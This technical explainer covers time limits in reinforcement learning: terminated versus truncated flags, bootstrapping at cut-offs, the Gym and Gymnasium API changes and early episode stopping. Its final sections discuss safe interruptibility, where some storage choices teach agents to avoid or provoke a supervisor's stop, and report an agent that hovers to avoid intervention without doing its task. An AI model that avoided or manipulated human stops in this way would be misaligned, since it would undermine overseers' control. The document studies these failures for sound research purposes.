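How a designer should handle a time limit depends on whether it will still apply after training. A trading program, for example, may still have to sell its shares before the market closes. *Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding* gives medical treatment and financial trading as examples of decisions over one fixed period. When the limit still applies, reaching it is a termination, and the agent needs to know how much time it has left.

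### Why the remaining time is part of the state

A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next, so in a task with a deadline of T steps, it has to include the time left. Pardo and colleagues describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, except in the last copy, where every action leads to the absorbing state. An agent that doesn't observe the time left can't tell which copy it is in, so two states with the same posture look identical to it even if one has 900 steps left and the other has 3. This is called state aliasing.

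The expert walker, at 3 per step, shows how much the value of a posture can vary under a real deadline of 1000 steps:

| Steps left | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 300 | 3000 |
| 500 | 298 | 1500 |
| 100 | 190 | 300 |
| 10 | 29 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

A critic that receives only the posture as input and averages evenly over the episode gives a value of about 270 at γ = 0.99, which is 10% too low for most of the run and far too high near the end. At γ = 1 it gives about 1500, which is wrong at almost every step. Pardo and colleagues observed this problem in a simulated inverted pendulum with a 1000-step limit. The critic that also received the time quickly learned a value that falls towards the deadline, while the critic without it slowly learned a constant.

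An agent without a clock sees the deadline as a random chance that the episode will end. CaT adds such a chance on purpose, but here its size depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its start state for a whole episode of T = 10 steps, one step in 10 from that state ends the episode, so the apparent chance is 1/T, or 10%. If it always leaves the start state at once, the apparent chance there is zero. The environment therefore seems to change whenever the policy changes, and experience stored under an older policy gives the wrong chance of ending.

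Bootstrapping can spread the error further. In Pardo and colleagues' small gridworld, an agent that couldn't observe the remaining time headed for goals it didn't have time to reach. Summing the actual rewards instead of bootstrapping avoids that error, but it doesn't help when the best action depends on the time left.

### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues built a minimal task of this kind. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

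A jump with n steps left pays 1 and is followed by n − 1 steps in the trap, so without discounting it returns

1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n

Jumping returns −8 with ten steps left, 0 with two steps left, and 1 only on the last step. The best policy is to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump.

An agent with a clock can work backwards to learn that it should stay until the last step and then jump. With one step left, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so it jumps. With two steps left, jumping is worth 0, while staying leads to a state worth 1, so it stays. The same comparison favours staying at every earlier step.

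An agent that can't observe the time must follow the same rule at every step in A. If it always jumps, it jumps on the first step and gets a return of −8 when T is 10. It could also jump at random, but most of its jumps would come too early. Without discounting, its best policy when T is 3 or more is to stay put and earn nothing, so more training can't raise its average return above zero. Pardo and colleagues conclude that this policy is best whenever T is more than 1, but when T is 2, jumping with probability one half earns 0.25 on average.

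### The Queue of Cars problem

In Last Moment, the agent needs the clock for a single decision, but in Queue of Cars, the amount of risk worth taking changes throughout the episode. The agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The other 10% of the time, the car presumably stays where it is. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

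At the start, with 100 steps left, a car that stays in the queue almost always gets out, while a car that always overtakes crashes before getting out about 65% of the time. With nine steps left, the car that stays in the queue gets out in only 0.2% of runs, and the car that overtakes gets out in about 13%.

The best choice can flip within a single step. The table gives the chance of reaching the exit from one slot away, assuming the best choice on any later step:

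| Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

An agent that sees only its position has to use the same mix of the two actions in both rows. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO. The agents with a clock learned to adjust their overtaking to both the time left and the distance to the exit, while those without one settled on worse mixes that varied with the random seed.

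### The comparison on 19 control tasks

These two problems were designed to require a clock, so they don't show how often one matters in ordinary tasks. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, including Walker2d. The input was a single number scaled between −1 and 1. Episodes were limited to 50 steps in Reacher and 1000 in every other task, and the researchers trained ten agents per setting.

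At γ = 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often learned equally well at first. The version without a clock then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and on a simulated humanoid. Early in training, agents fall long before step 1000 and rarely reach the deadline. As they improve, they start to reach it, and similar-looking states then begin to give inconsistent returns. A designer who compares the two versions early in training would often see no benefit from the clock.

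At γ = 1, the agent without a clock often diverged drastically, as one would expect from the walker's values. With discounting, the deadline barely affects values for most of the episode, because rewards hundreds of steps away hardly count. Without discounting, every step of delay changes the value.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent without a clock sometimes learned at γ = 1 to stand still and collect the alive bonus. With a bonus of 1 per step and a limit of 300, a fall at step 10 loses 290 in later bonuses at γ = 1 but only about 95 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that doesn't discount has more reason to stand still. An agent with a clock loses just as much by falling, though, so the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. Pardo and colleagues report that training without a clock was highly unstable at large discount factors, and an agent with an inaccurate critic may well settle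 for the alive bonus because it can collect it reliably.

The clock improved results on many tasks, but not all. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents often manage without one. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the discount factor may be low enough that not knowing the remaining time has little effect. The observations may also contain clues to the time, such as the distance travelled, or the agent may rarely visit the same state at different times. A network with memory can recover some of the missing information, but adding the clock is simpler.

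### The photo finish

With a limit of 300 steps, the Hopper agents that could observe the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, because the episode would be over before the fall mattered. Pardo and colleagues call this a photo finish, after sprinters who lunge at the line.

Suppose hopping earns 3 per step, and a lunge earns 5 per step for five steps before the robot hits the ground. At γ = 0.99, five steps of hopping return about 15 and the lunge returns about 25. If the deadline is five steps away, lunging returns about 10 more than hopping. With no deadline, continued hopping returns about 300, so lunging loses about 275.

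A robot in a 300-step race should dive at the end, but if the robot has to keep walking, the dive is a fall that, as Pardo and colleagues point out, would end the run if the simulation continued past step 300. Tests that also stop at step 300 would give the diving robot the higher score and would not reveal the fall. When a time limit exists only for convenience, giving the agent a clock therefore makes it better at exploiting the limit. The designer should instead bootstrap from the last state, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping.

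### Supplying the clock

Researchers in dynamic programming and optimal control had long treated the remaining time as part of problems with deadlines when Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Harada notes that adding time to the state can turn a task with a deadline into an ordinary endless one, but argues that applying the standard algorithms to it is inefficient because they don't use what the designer already knows about the task's structure.

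*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats time as an extra index on the table of values, so a deadline of 1,000 steps increases the table for a maze with 400 squares and four actions from 1,600 entries to 1.6 million. If the entries are learned separately, the agent needs experience for each one.

If the clock affects only when the episode ends, an agent can learn about every possible deadline from a single move. After one jump and one step in the trap, an agent in Last Moment has all the rewards it needs to work out the value of jumping with 2, 10 or 1000 steps left. Pardo and colleagues explain that their method doesn't use this shortcut because it also covers tasks whose rewards or movements change with time.

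The designer has to choose whether the agent observes the time elapsed or the time remaining. Gymnasium has a wrapper, code placed around an environment, that adds the current step number to the observation. This is enough if the time limit never changes. If the limit varies between episodes, the agent needs the remaining time, because step 200 might be the middle of one episode and the end of another. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) studies agents that have to adapt to such changing limits.

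The clock's scale also matters, because an unscaled clock can swamp the other inputs to a neural network. In a CartPole example in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers*, the clock runs from 0 to 500, while the four starting readings for the cart and pole are all smaller than 0.04.

A clock also lets the agent ignore its surroundings. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, the agent can learn a fixed sequence of actions indexed by time, which would fail after the first unexpected push. The wrapper in SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* has a test mode for this that holds the time input at zero. But zero normally means that no time is left, so a Hopper that had learned to dive at the end of an episode might dive on its first step without having memorised any sequence. Random starting states and pushes during the test are a cleaner check.

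### Robots and language models that are told the time

Recent experiments suggest that telling a policy how much time remains changes its behaviour only if the reward depends on that time. In *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, Jia and Chen (2025) trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking cubes, pouring grains and opening a drawer. Their full method gives the policy the remaining time, penalises it for finishing early or late, and limits how violently objects may move, more strictly when there is more time.

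In simulation, a version with the clock as an input but without the other two parts behaved much the same on every schedule, and often waited before acting. Jia and Chen trained their comparison policies as if the task had no end, treating timeouts as truncations. The agent therefore lost no future reward when time ran out, which probably explains why its behavior barely changed with the schedule.

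Adding only the penalty for bad timing helped, but the arm still tended to wait and then rush. Waiting is a correct solution under that reward, as in Last Moment, because the penalty depends only on when the arm finishes. The limit on violent motion encouraged the arm to start early and move gently. With the full method and twice the minimum time, the real arm stacked cubes in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for a policy trained without a clock.

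Language models can also fail to use time information they already have. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model had 240 to 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract, with each message using up time at 150 words per minute. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the agents heard the limit only at the start, and in 32% when they saw the seconds left at every turn. When the limit was on the number of turns instead, it reached a deal in at least 98%.

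Unlike the agent in Last Moment, these agents could have worked out the time, because they saw the whole conversation and knew the speaking rate. Telling them to work it out raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. A vague reminder to hurry worked better than the countdown, which significantly improved only five of the ten model configurations. Sehgal and colleagues changed only the prompts, so the results don't show what training would do.

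*AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can predict and control how long they work. It cites an earlier test, TicToc, in which agents with timestamps still misjudged when their information was out of date. *Timely Machine* (2026) makes time part of the reward. During reinforcement learning, the model can call a timer to check how long it has been working. On general reasoning tasks, a correct answer earns 0.5, proper formatting earns 0.1, and the term for using time well has a weight of 0.4. The timer multiplies real elapsed time by a set factor and adds random noise so that the model learns to work at different computing speeds.

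## Time limits that exist only for training

Many training environments stop a run after a fixed number of steps, such as 1000 in Walker2d, even though the task has no deadline. The agent should then learn as if the limit weren't there, so it shouldn't be given the remaining time, which led the Hopper to dive.

The common mistake is to record the cut-off as a termination, which trains the critic to predict that a robot walking normally is about to stop receiving reward.

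### How large the error is

Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step and would do so forever. At γ = 0.99, its state is worth 100. A time limit stops each episode after T steps, and the critic can't see the clock, so every step looks the same to it. One transition in T has a target of 1, and all the others have a target of 1 + γV. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

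| Limit T | Estimate at γ = 0.99 (true value 100) | Estimate at γ = 0.999 (true value 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 91 | 500 |
| 300 | 75 | 231 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 50 | 34 | 48 |

This is the value of an endless task with a discount factor of γ(1 − 1/T). With a limit of 100 steps, a γ of 0.99 gives an effective discount factor of about 0.98. If a designer raises γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted but keeps the 100-step limit, the effective discount factor is still only about 0.989.

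The error changes behaviour because it shrinks the loss from a real failure. With T = 100, a fall reduces the agent's estimated return by 50 instead of 100. In the earlier choice between a safe gait and one that earns 10% more but sometimes falls, the agent would accept about two falls in 1000 steps instead of one. If every step gives a reward of −1, the critic instead underestimates the penalty for wandering forever, valuing it at −50 when the true value is −100.

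A critic that learns from summed rewards does even worse. Over a 100-step episode, the sums average about 37, because the sum at every step, not just the last step, leaves out the rewards after the cut.

The formula also assumes that cut-offs fall evenly on all states. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent observes how far it has travelled, it reaches the most distant states only just before the limit. The critic then learns values near zero for these states, and the agent has little reason to stay upright once it reaches them.

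### Bootstrapping at the cut-off

Partial-episode bootstrapping adds the critic's estimate of the state where the run stopped. For a state with n steps left before the cut-off, Pardo and colleagues write the value as

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s_last)]

where E is the average over possible runs. With a reward of 1 per step and 50 steps left, the observed rewards add up to 39.5 and the critic's estimate contributes 0.605 × 100 = 60.5. The total is 100, whatever the limit. The agent never learns from a transition between the last state of one episode and the first state of the next, so the designer can reset the environment as often as needed.

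PPO needs a little more care because it doesn't use one-step targets. It estimates an advantage for each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, starts from the one-step surprise δ and works backwards through the episode:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A = δ + γλA′

Here A′ is the advantage of the next step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a surprise spreads back to earlier actions. Two things have to happen at the end of an episode. The value of the next state drops out only if the episode terminated, but the link to A′ breaks after either kind of ending, because A′ belongs to the next episode. *rl-triton* uses separate flags for this:

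δ = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′) − V(s)

A = δ + γλ(1 − ended)A′

The first flag is 1 only at a termination, and the second is 1 at a termination or a truncation. At a truncation, V(s′) must be the value of the state where the run stopped.

Suppose the critic has the correct value of 100 everywhere, the reward is 1 per step, and λ is 0.95. Every δ is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the code treats the cut-off as a termination, the last δ is 1 − 100 = −99. This lowers the advantage estimate by about 54 for the action ten steps earlier and by about 5 for the action fifty steps earlier. PPO then makes all of these actions less likely, although none of them did any harm.

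### Two opposite errors in one gridworld

A small test shows that a single wrong flag can produce errors in both directions. In the Two-Goal Gridworld of Pardo and colleagues, the agent earns 50 for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left one. Each move costs 1, and staying put costs nothing. An episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps or at a goal. They trained three agents with tabular Q-learning at γ = 0.99:

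- The standard agent counts the three-step limit as a termination and has no clock. It always heads for the closest goal, even without enough time to get there.
- The agent with a clock heads for the closest goal if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays where it is.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal that pays 50, however far away it is.

The second agent has the best policy if the three-step limit is real, and the third has the best policy if it isn't. The standard agent's policy suits neither task. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, about a third of its updates treat the episode as over and two thirds bootstrap from the next cell, so its estimate is

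v = −1 + (2/3) × γ × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

The table compares this rule's results with the correct values for the two tasks, using cells where the smaller goal has no effect.

| Moves to the larger goal | Correct value with three steps left | Standard agent's estimate | Correct value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
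| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

The estimated value of 6.9 for a cell five moves from the goal is wrong whether the time limit is real or exists only for training. If the limit is real, the correct value is 0, because the agent can't arrive in time and does best to stay still. The estimate is above 0 because updates passed value back from cells closer to the goal. If the limit exists only for training, the correct value is 43.1, and the estimate is far too low because a third of the updates left out future rewards.

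With bootstrapping at the cut-off, the agent gives up the nearer reward whenever the farther one is worth more after discounting. From a cell next to the smaller goal and seven moves from the larger one, it can collect 19 at once or a discounted total of about 40, so it walks to the larger goal. It learns this seven-move route from episodes of at most three steps, because the critic's value estimates link many short pieces of experience.

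### What happened in larger tasks

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit significantly outperformed the standard one. They also trained a standard agent with the default limit of 1000 steps. By the formula above, the error should affect this agent less.

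The scores are discounted sums of rewards, though. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1000 steps into the test has a weight of about 0.00004, so the score barely reflects the rest of the million steps. The paper also reports that a Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, which is better evidence of lasting performance. The training episodes were 200 steps long according to the paper's introduction and 300 according to its description of the experiment, but either way the agent hopped for thousands of times longer than any episode it had trained on.

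The Infinite Cube Pusher task has no terminal states. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target, and each time the cube touches the target, the agent earns 1 and the target moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough to reach one target in most cases, and test episodes lasted 1000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets per test episode than the standard agent, which treated the time limit as a termination. By the formula, treating a 50-step limit this way lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.97, so a target 40 steps away counts for 0.31 instead of 0.68. Since targets are the only source of reward, the standard agent had much less to learn from.

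The error does more damage when an algorithm reuses old data. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a large replay buffer, the store of past experience an algorithm learns from, can badly hurt learning. One of their tests was a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 seeds, then made a single change, which was to bootstrap at the limit. Learning became much faster, and the size of the buffer made almost no difference.

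They argue that timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records of them go out of date. The reward of -1 per step adds to the problem, because treating a timeout as a real ending implies that the penalties stop there. The agent therefore overestimates the value of cells where it once ran out of time. A large buffer keeps those records long after the agent has learned to avoid such cells.

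Reda and colleagues found similar gains with TD3 on the PyBullet walking robots, averaged over ten runs. The gains were largest on Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with no fall condition, because these two reach the time limit more often. Every HalfCheetah episode ends at the time limit of 1000 steps, so the standard algorithm is wrong each time it records a terminal state.

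An average error of 9% at a limit of 1000 could explain such gains because the error is spread unevenly over the updates. TD3 trained on batches of 100 transitions in this study, so about one HalfCheetah batch in ten contained a false ending. With a reward of 1 per step and a critic that has settled at 91, an ordinary target differs from the estimate by about 0.1, while a false ending differs by 90. Because the critic trains on squared error, that one transition accounts for most of the batch's loss.

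### From one flag to two

OpenAI's Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor and for years the most common environment software, made this mistake easy. After each step it returned a single flag, "done", that signaled when to reset the environment. A separate dictionary recorded whether a time limit had caused the ending. Code that didn't check this dictionary used "done" both to reset the environment and to drop future rewards from the learning target.

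The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* claimed that a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect for this reason, but the maintainers published little evidence for it. In July 2022 they checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known Q-learning algorithm that uses neural networks), and only one handled the two endings correctly. The exception was Google's TensorFlow Agents, whose environments return a discount factor instead of a "done" flag.

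Gym 0.25 introduced separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags, which became the default in v0.26 (Farama Foundation, *v0.26.0 Release Notes*). Gymnasium, which began as a copy of that version, kept them. The developers had considered less disruptive options, such as a "done" flag that also carried the cause of the ending. The Farama Foundation rejected this because old code would have kept running without an error and ignored the new information. It rejected having the environment return a discount factor partly for the same reason and partly because the environment shouldn't determine how the algorithm learns.

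People forced to update old code can still update it wrongly. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a simple fix that sets "done" to true if either "terminated" or "truncated" is true, and describes it as working for many cases. This is correct for deciding when to reset. But using the same variable in the learning target brings back the old error of treating a time limit as a true ending, in code that looks up to date. The guide also shows the correct target, which drops the estimated value of future rewards only when "terminated" is true.

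Some software still uses a single flag for both termination and truncation. PufferLib 3.0, a library built for very fast simulation, has only a "dones" flag in its advantage routine and no way to supply a value at a cut-off, so the benchmarks in *rl-triton* couldn't compare the two libraries on truncated episodes. Speed is a weak reason to leave out the distinction. On one high-end graphics card, rl-triton's truncation-aware advantage routine takes about 40% longer than its plain one, but with a large policy network, the whole advantage calculation takes less than 0.1% of a PPO update when run in parallel.

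### Errors that two flags don't prevent

Training usually runs many copies of an environment in parallel, and each copy resets itself when its episode ends. Bootstrapping needs the state where the run stopped, but the reset may already have replaced it with the first state of the next episode. According to PyTorch, Gym versions before 0.22 didn't return the final observation. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library fills in the missing observation with NaN ("not a number"), which at least keeps a mistaken bootstrap from going unnoticed.

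Suppose a robot is stuck in a corner worth 5 when the time limit arrives, and a fresh start is worth 60. The correct target is about 5 plus the reward. If the code uses the state after the reset, the target is about 59 plus the reward, and the critic learns to overestimate the corner's value.

Gymnasium now has two main ways to handle resets. By default, it returns the final observation as usual, and the next call ignores the agent's action, resets that copy of the environment and returns a reward of zero. The other mode resets at once and keeps the final observation in a separate field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* made the first behaviour standard. According to its *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the second returned as an option in version 1.1, in February 2025, after users asked for it.

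With immediate resets, the code has to fetch the final observation from the separate field. With delayed resets, the data contain a false step from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. The blogger pseudo-rnd-thoughts warns in *The Value of Autoresetting* that code has to leave these steps out. Otherwise the critic learns that a robot lying on the floor earns 0 and is then standing at the start of a new episode, so it values lying on the floor at about 59 in the example. The step in which the robot falls still has the right target, because its termination flag removes the next state's value. But a neural network gives similar estimates to similar postures, so it may overestimate the value of a robot that is about to fall.

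Resets also affected the records that designers use to look for such problems. Before a correction in version 1.5.0, Gymnasium's episode statistics could add up rewards and lengths across several episodes when copies of an environment reset themselves, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common*.

**An algorithm can count the final value twice.** An algorithm that collects fixed-length windows of experience has to include the value of whatever follows the last step. When it sums rewards, it starts from that value and works backwards. When it computes advantages, it has to start from zero, because the last δ already includes the value. Starting the advantage calculation from the value counts it twice. With the critic at 100 and every δ at zero, this mistake gives the last action an advantage of about 94 instead of 0, and the action ten steps earlier about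 51. *rl-triton* describes such results as finite and plausible-looking, so a test that only looks for invalid numbers won't catch them. The library checks every routine against a separate, slower implementation.

Gymnasium's time-limit code sets "truncated" to true on the last step without checking whether the robot also fell, so a fall on step 1000 returns both flags as true. Learning code must treat that step as a termination, because a fallen robot has no future reward to estimate. The target in the migration guide does this correctly because it uses only "terminated", but code that checks for truncation first and then bootstraps will wrongly add an estimate of future reward.

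The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.2 Release Notes* explain that the old single flag couldn't represent an episode that terminates and reaches its time limit on the same step, so the conversion between the two systems treats it as a termination. This is rare for most policies but common for a robot that dives just before the limit, which is the behaviour the designer wants to discourage. The critic's estimate for the fallen robot is also unreliable, because the critic never receives a training target for a terminal state.

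### What bootstrapping can't repair

Bootstrapping at a time limit relies on the critic's value estimate for the last state, V(s_last). An error in that estimate reaches a state n steps earlier with weight γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the first state of a 300-step episode receives about 5% of the error, and the first state of a 50-step episode receives about 60%. Very short episodes give the agent more fresh starts but depend heavily on a critic that may have been trained on few runs that continue past the cutoff.

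Value estimates are least reliable when every episode starts in the same state and the observations reveal the distance travelled. The agent never acts in the farthest states it reaches, so no target corrects their estimates. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the starting states enough that some episodes begin where others stop. They also note that when a designer trains an agent from starts that move gradually farther from the goal, an episode can stop as soon as the agent enters a state with a reliable estimate, and the critic's value can replace the remaining return.

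A pure Monte Carlo method sums only observed rewards, so it can't bootstrap. A designer who uses one can instead lengthen the episodes or drop the last steps of each from the training data. At γ = 0.99, the return from a step with at least 300 steps after it misses at most 5% of the value of a constant reward stream. Dropping the last 300 steps of a 1000-step episode removes most of the error but discards 30% of the data. If the episodes are only 300 steps long, it leaves no data.

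The fix also depends on the designer labelling the ending correctly. If the code records an exit from the permitted area as a truncation, as the Farama Foundation classifies it, the agent gets the same credit for leaving the area as for continuing to run inside it. If the boundary is the edge of a roof, the robot learns that going over it carries no penalty. The critic has no data from beyond the edge, so its estimate there may be close to the value of running on solid ground. If a stop by a human overseer is also labelled a truncation, the agent loses no credit for being stopped, and that choice needs its own justification.

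A check on the label is to ask whether the trained system could carry on from the same point.

### Stopping unpromising episodes early

A correctly handled cut-off carries no penalty, so a designer can put it anywhere, including at points that depend on how the run is going. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proposes LEAST, a method that resets the environment when an episode looks unpromising. The paper compares the habit of finishing every episode to the sunk cost fallacy, people's tendency to continue something because of what they have already put into it.

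LEAST keeps the critic's Q-values from recent episodes, sorted by step number, and takes the median for each step. The basic rule stops the episode if the current Q-value is below the median for that step. A weight then adjusts the threshold to protect unfamiliar situations:

weight = (median size of the critic's recent gradients at this step) / (current gradient size)

A large gradient means the critic still has a lot to learn from the current state. Suppose the median Q-value is 100 and the current one is 80. If the gradient has its usual size, the weight is 1 and the threshold stays at 100, so the episode stops. If the gradient is twice its usual size, the weight is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 50, so the episode continues. When the median is negative, LEAST divides it by the weight instead of multiplying, so that a large gradient still makes stopping less likely. If early stops become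 frequent, LEAST adds more random noise to the agent's actions to keep it from returning to the same poor route after each reset.

Liu and colleagues got their best results when they multiplied the median by a weight between 0.3 and 0.6. With a median of 100, that means stopping only below roughly 30 to 60. This is less drastic than stopping below the median itself, which is higher than about half of all past values.

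The first tests of LEAST used SAC in mazes full of long dead ends. Over a million training steps and five seeds, the ordinary agent's score fell to about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer, while the score with LEAST barely fell. On four simulated robot tasks, LEAST improved the final performance of TD3, SAC and REDQ, which uses many critics. The gains were largest on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, TD3 with LEAST learned more slowly at first but finished higher. With camera images as input, LEAST reduced the training needed to converge by about 30% on one of the four tasks.

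The main comparisons are against agents that run every episode to its full length, so part of the gain could come from more frequent resets, which a shorter fixed limit would also provide. The maze results are stronger evidence for choosing the stopping point, because a fixed limit applies whether or not the agent is wasting steps deep in a dead end.

Liu and colleagues found that LEAST may also increase the spread of scores between runs, and that its results depend on its settings. On Ant, it scored 6836 on average when it started with a record of 250 episodes, but 4718 with a record of 50, where the spread between runs was more than three times as large. The Ant score also fell when LEAST began stopping episodes too early in training, from 6836 with a start at 750,000 steps to 5492 with a start at 250,000.

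Whether these stops act as rewards or penalties again depends on the termination flag. The published pseudocode stores each step as a state, action, reward and next state, with no marker for the end of the episode, so the critic bootstraps past every stop. A real implementation still needs a marker for falls. If it also marked LEAST's stops as terminations, the critic would count no rewards after them. With positive rewards, this would lower the Q-values of the states before the stop, and LEAST would stop there even sooner next time. With negative rewards, it would raise those Q-values, and the agent would learn to trigger the stop by making the episode look unpromising.

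Even with correct bootstrapping, the method uses the critic both to choose where to stop and to estimate what would have followed. If the critic's estimate for a state is too low, the agent rarely continues from that state and so rarely gathers the data that would correct the estimate. The gradient weight is meant to prevent this, but a critic can be wrong about a state and still produce small gradients there, because its targets come from its own estimates of the states that follow.

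## Episodes stopped by a person

When a supervisor presses an emergency stop, the run ends for a reason that the reward function usually doesn't include. The designer still has to choose how to store the last step, and that choice determines what the agent learns about being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing for an interrupted trip, so it averages 0.5 per trip outside and learns to stay indoors and sort, although the designer never meant to discourage outdoor work.

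### Three ways to store a stop

The code can store the last step as a termination, store it as a truncation or delete it. Suppose a stop gives a reward of −1, an ordinary step gives 0, and γ is 0.99. The learning targets are:

| Last step | Target | If continuing is worth 5 | If continuing is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | γV(s′) | 4.95 | −4.95 |
| Stop stored as termination | −1 | −1 | −1 |
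| Stop stored as truncation | −1 + γV(s′) | 3.95 | −5.95 |

If a stop is treated as truncation, it always lowers the target by 1, the penalty the designer chose. If it is treated as termination, it lowers the target by 5.95 when the agent expects mostly positive future rewards and raises it by 3.95 when the agent expects mostly negative ones. An agent that expects mostly negative rewards therefore learns to provoke the supervisor into stopping it.

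As with time limits, treating the stop as a truncation is only as accurate as the critic's value estimate for the last state. If the supervisor stops every run there, there is no data on what would have followed, so the estimate is a guess.

Deleting stopped runs biases the data. The LessWrong post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which action a earns an average reward of 1/3 and action b earns 1/2. After a, the agent sometimes enters a state where the supervisor always stops it, and otherwise it earns 2/3. Deleting the stopped runs leaves only the 2/3 rewards for a, so a looks better than b. The agent then chooses a, and the supervisor has to stop it more often. Deleting only the last step causes a similar bias if the supervisor reacts to where an action led, because the deleted steps are the ones that turned out badly.

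### Why a stop with no penalty still had a cost

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, by Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, studies this choice on Lunar Lander, a Gymnasium task in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The agent starts from a prior policy that imitates demonstrations. A simulated expert supervises it and stops the run when the agent's action is worse than the expert's own by more than a set margin. The agent receives −1 when it is stopped and 0 otherwise, plus a separate penalty for departing from the prior policy.

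In the zero-reward test described earlier, Pronovost and colleagues stored stops as terminations. The policy should have stayed at the prior, but its success rate collapsed. They explain that a policy can't collect later rewards once the episode ends, so the loss of those rewards dominates the other terms.

That explanation requires the later rewards to add up to more than zero, but they don't in the objective as written in the paper. A policy identical to the prior earns exactly 0 per step, and departing from the prior can only lower that. Ending the episode should then be neutral for a policy that matches the prior, and even attractive to one that has drifted from it. The value of flying on must have been positive in the code, but the paper doesn't explain why.

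One plausible source, though this is an inference, is how the method measures closeness to the prior. It uses the logarithm of a narrow bell curve centred on the prior's action, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That logarithm peaks at about 2.1 per action dimension rather than 0. The learning algorithm, a version of SAC, also adds a term for the randomness of the actions, and the two terms cancel only if their weights match. Any positive remainder acts as an alive bonus, which makes the agent avoid stops once they count as terminations.

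The paper's remedy is to store the stop as a truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. Adding a constant to the reward then no longer affects how strongly the agent avoids stops, and the designer can set the penalty directly.

### Avoiding stops without doing the task

An agent can avoid being stopped and still fail at its task. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the simulated supervisor stopped the run only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. Pronovost and colleagues compared their method, RIFT, with RLIF, an earlier method that trains the agent only to avoid being stopped. The RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground, while the RIFT agent landed.

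Under RLIF, a lander that never descends gets a return of 0, the highest possible, so staying in the air is optimal. If the supervisor stops one landing attempt in ten, the average return for trying to land is about −0.1 before discounting. RIFT does better because its prior policy contains some information about how to land.

How much an agent can learn about the task from the stops depends on when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor stops only one mistake in one state, very many policies avoid all stops, including useless ones. The paper proves that no fixed rule for choosing among these policies is best for every possible task.

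When the stop came immediately after the mistake, RLIF succeeded in 62% of test landings and RIFT in 99%. When it came 32 steps later, RLIF's success rate fell to 1% and RIFT's stayed at 99%. RLIF is treated here as RIFT's objective with the weight on the prior set to zero, so the gap between them measures the benefit of staying near the prior, not the difference between termination and truncation.

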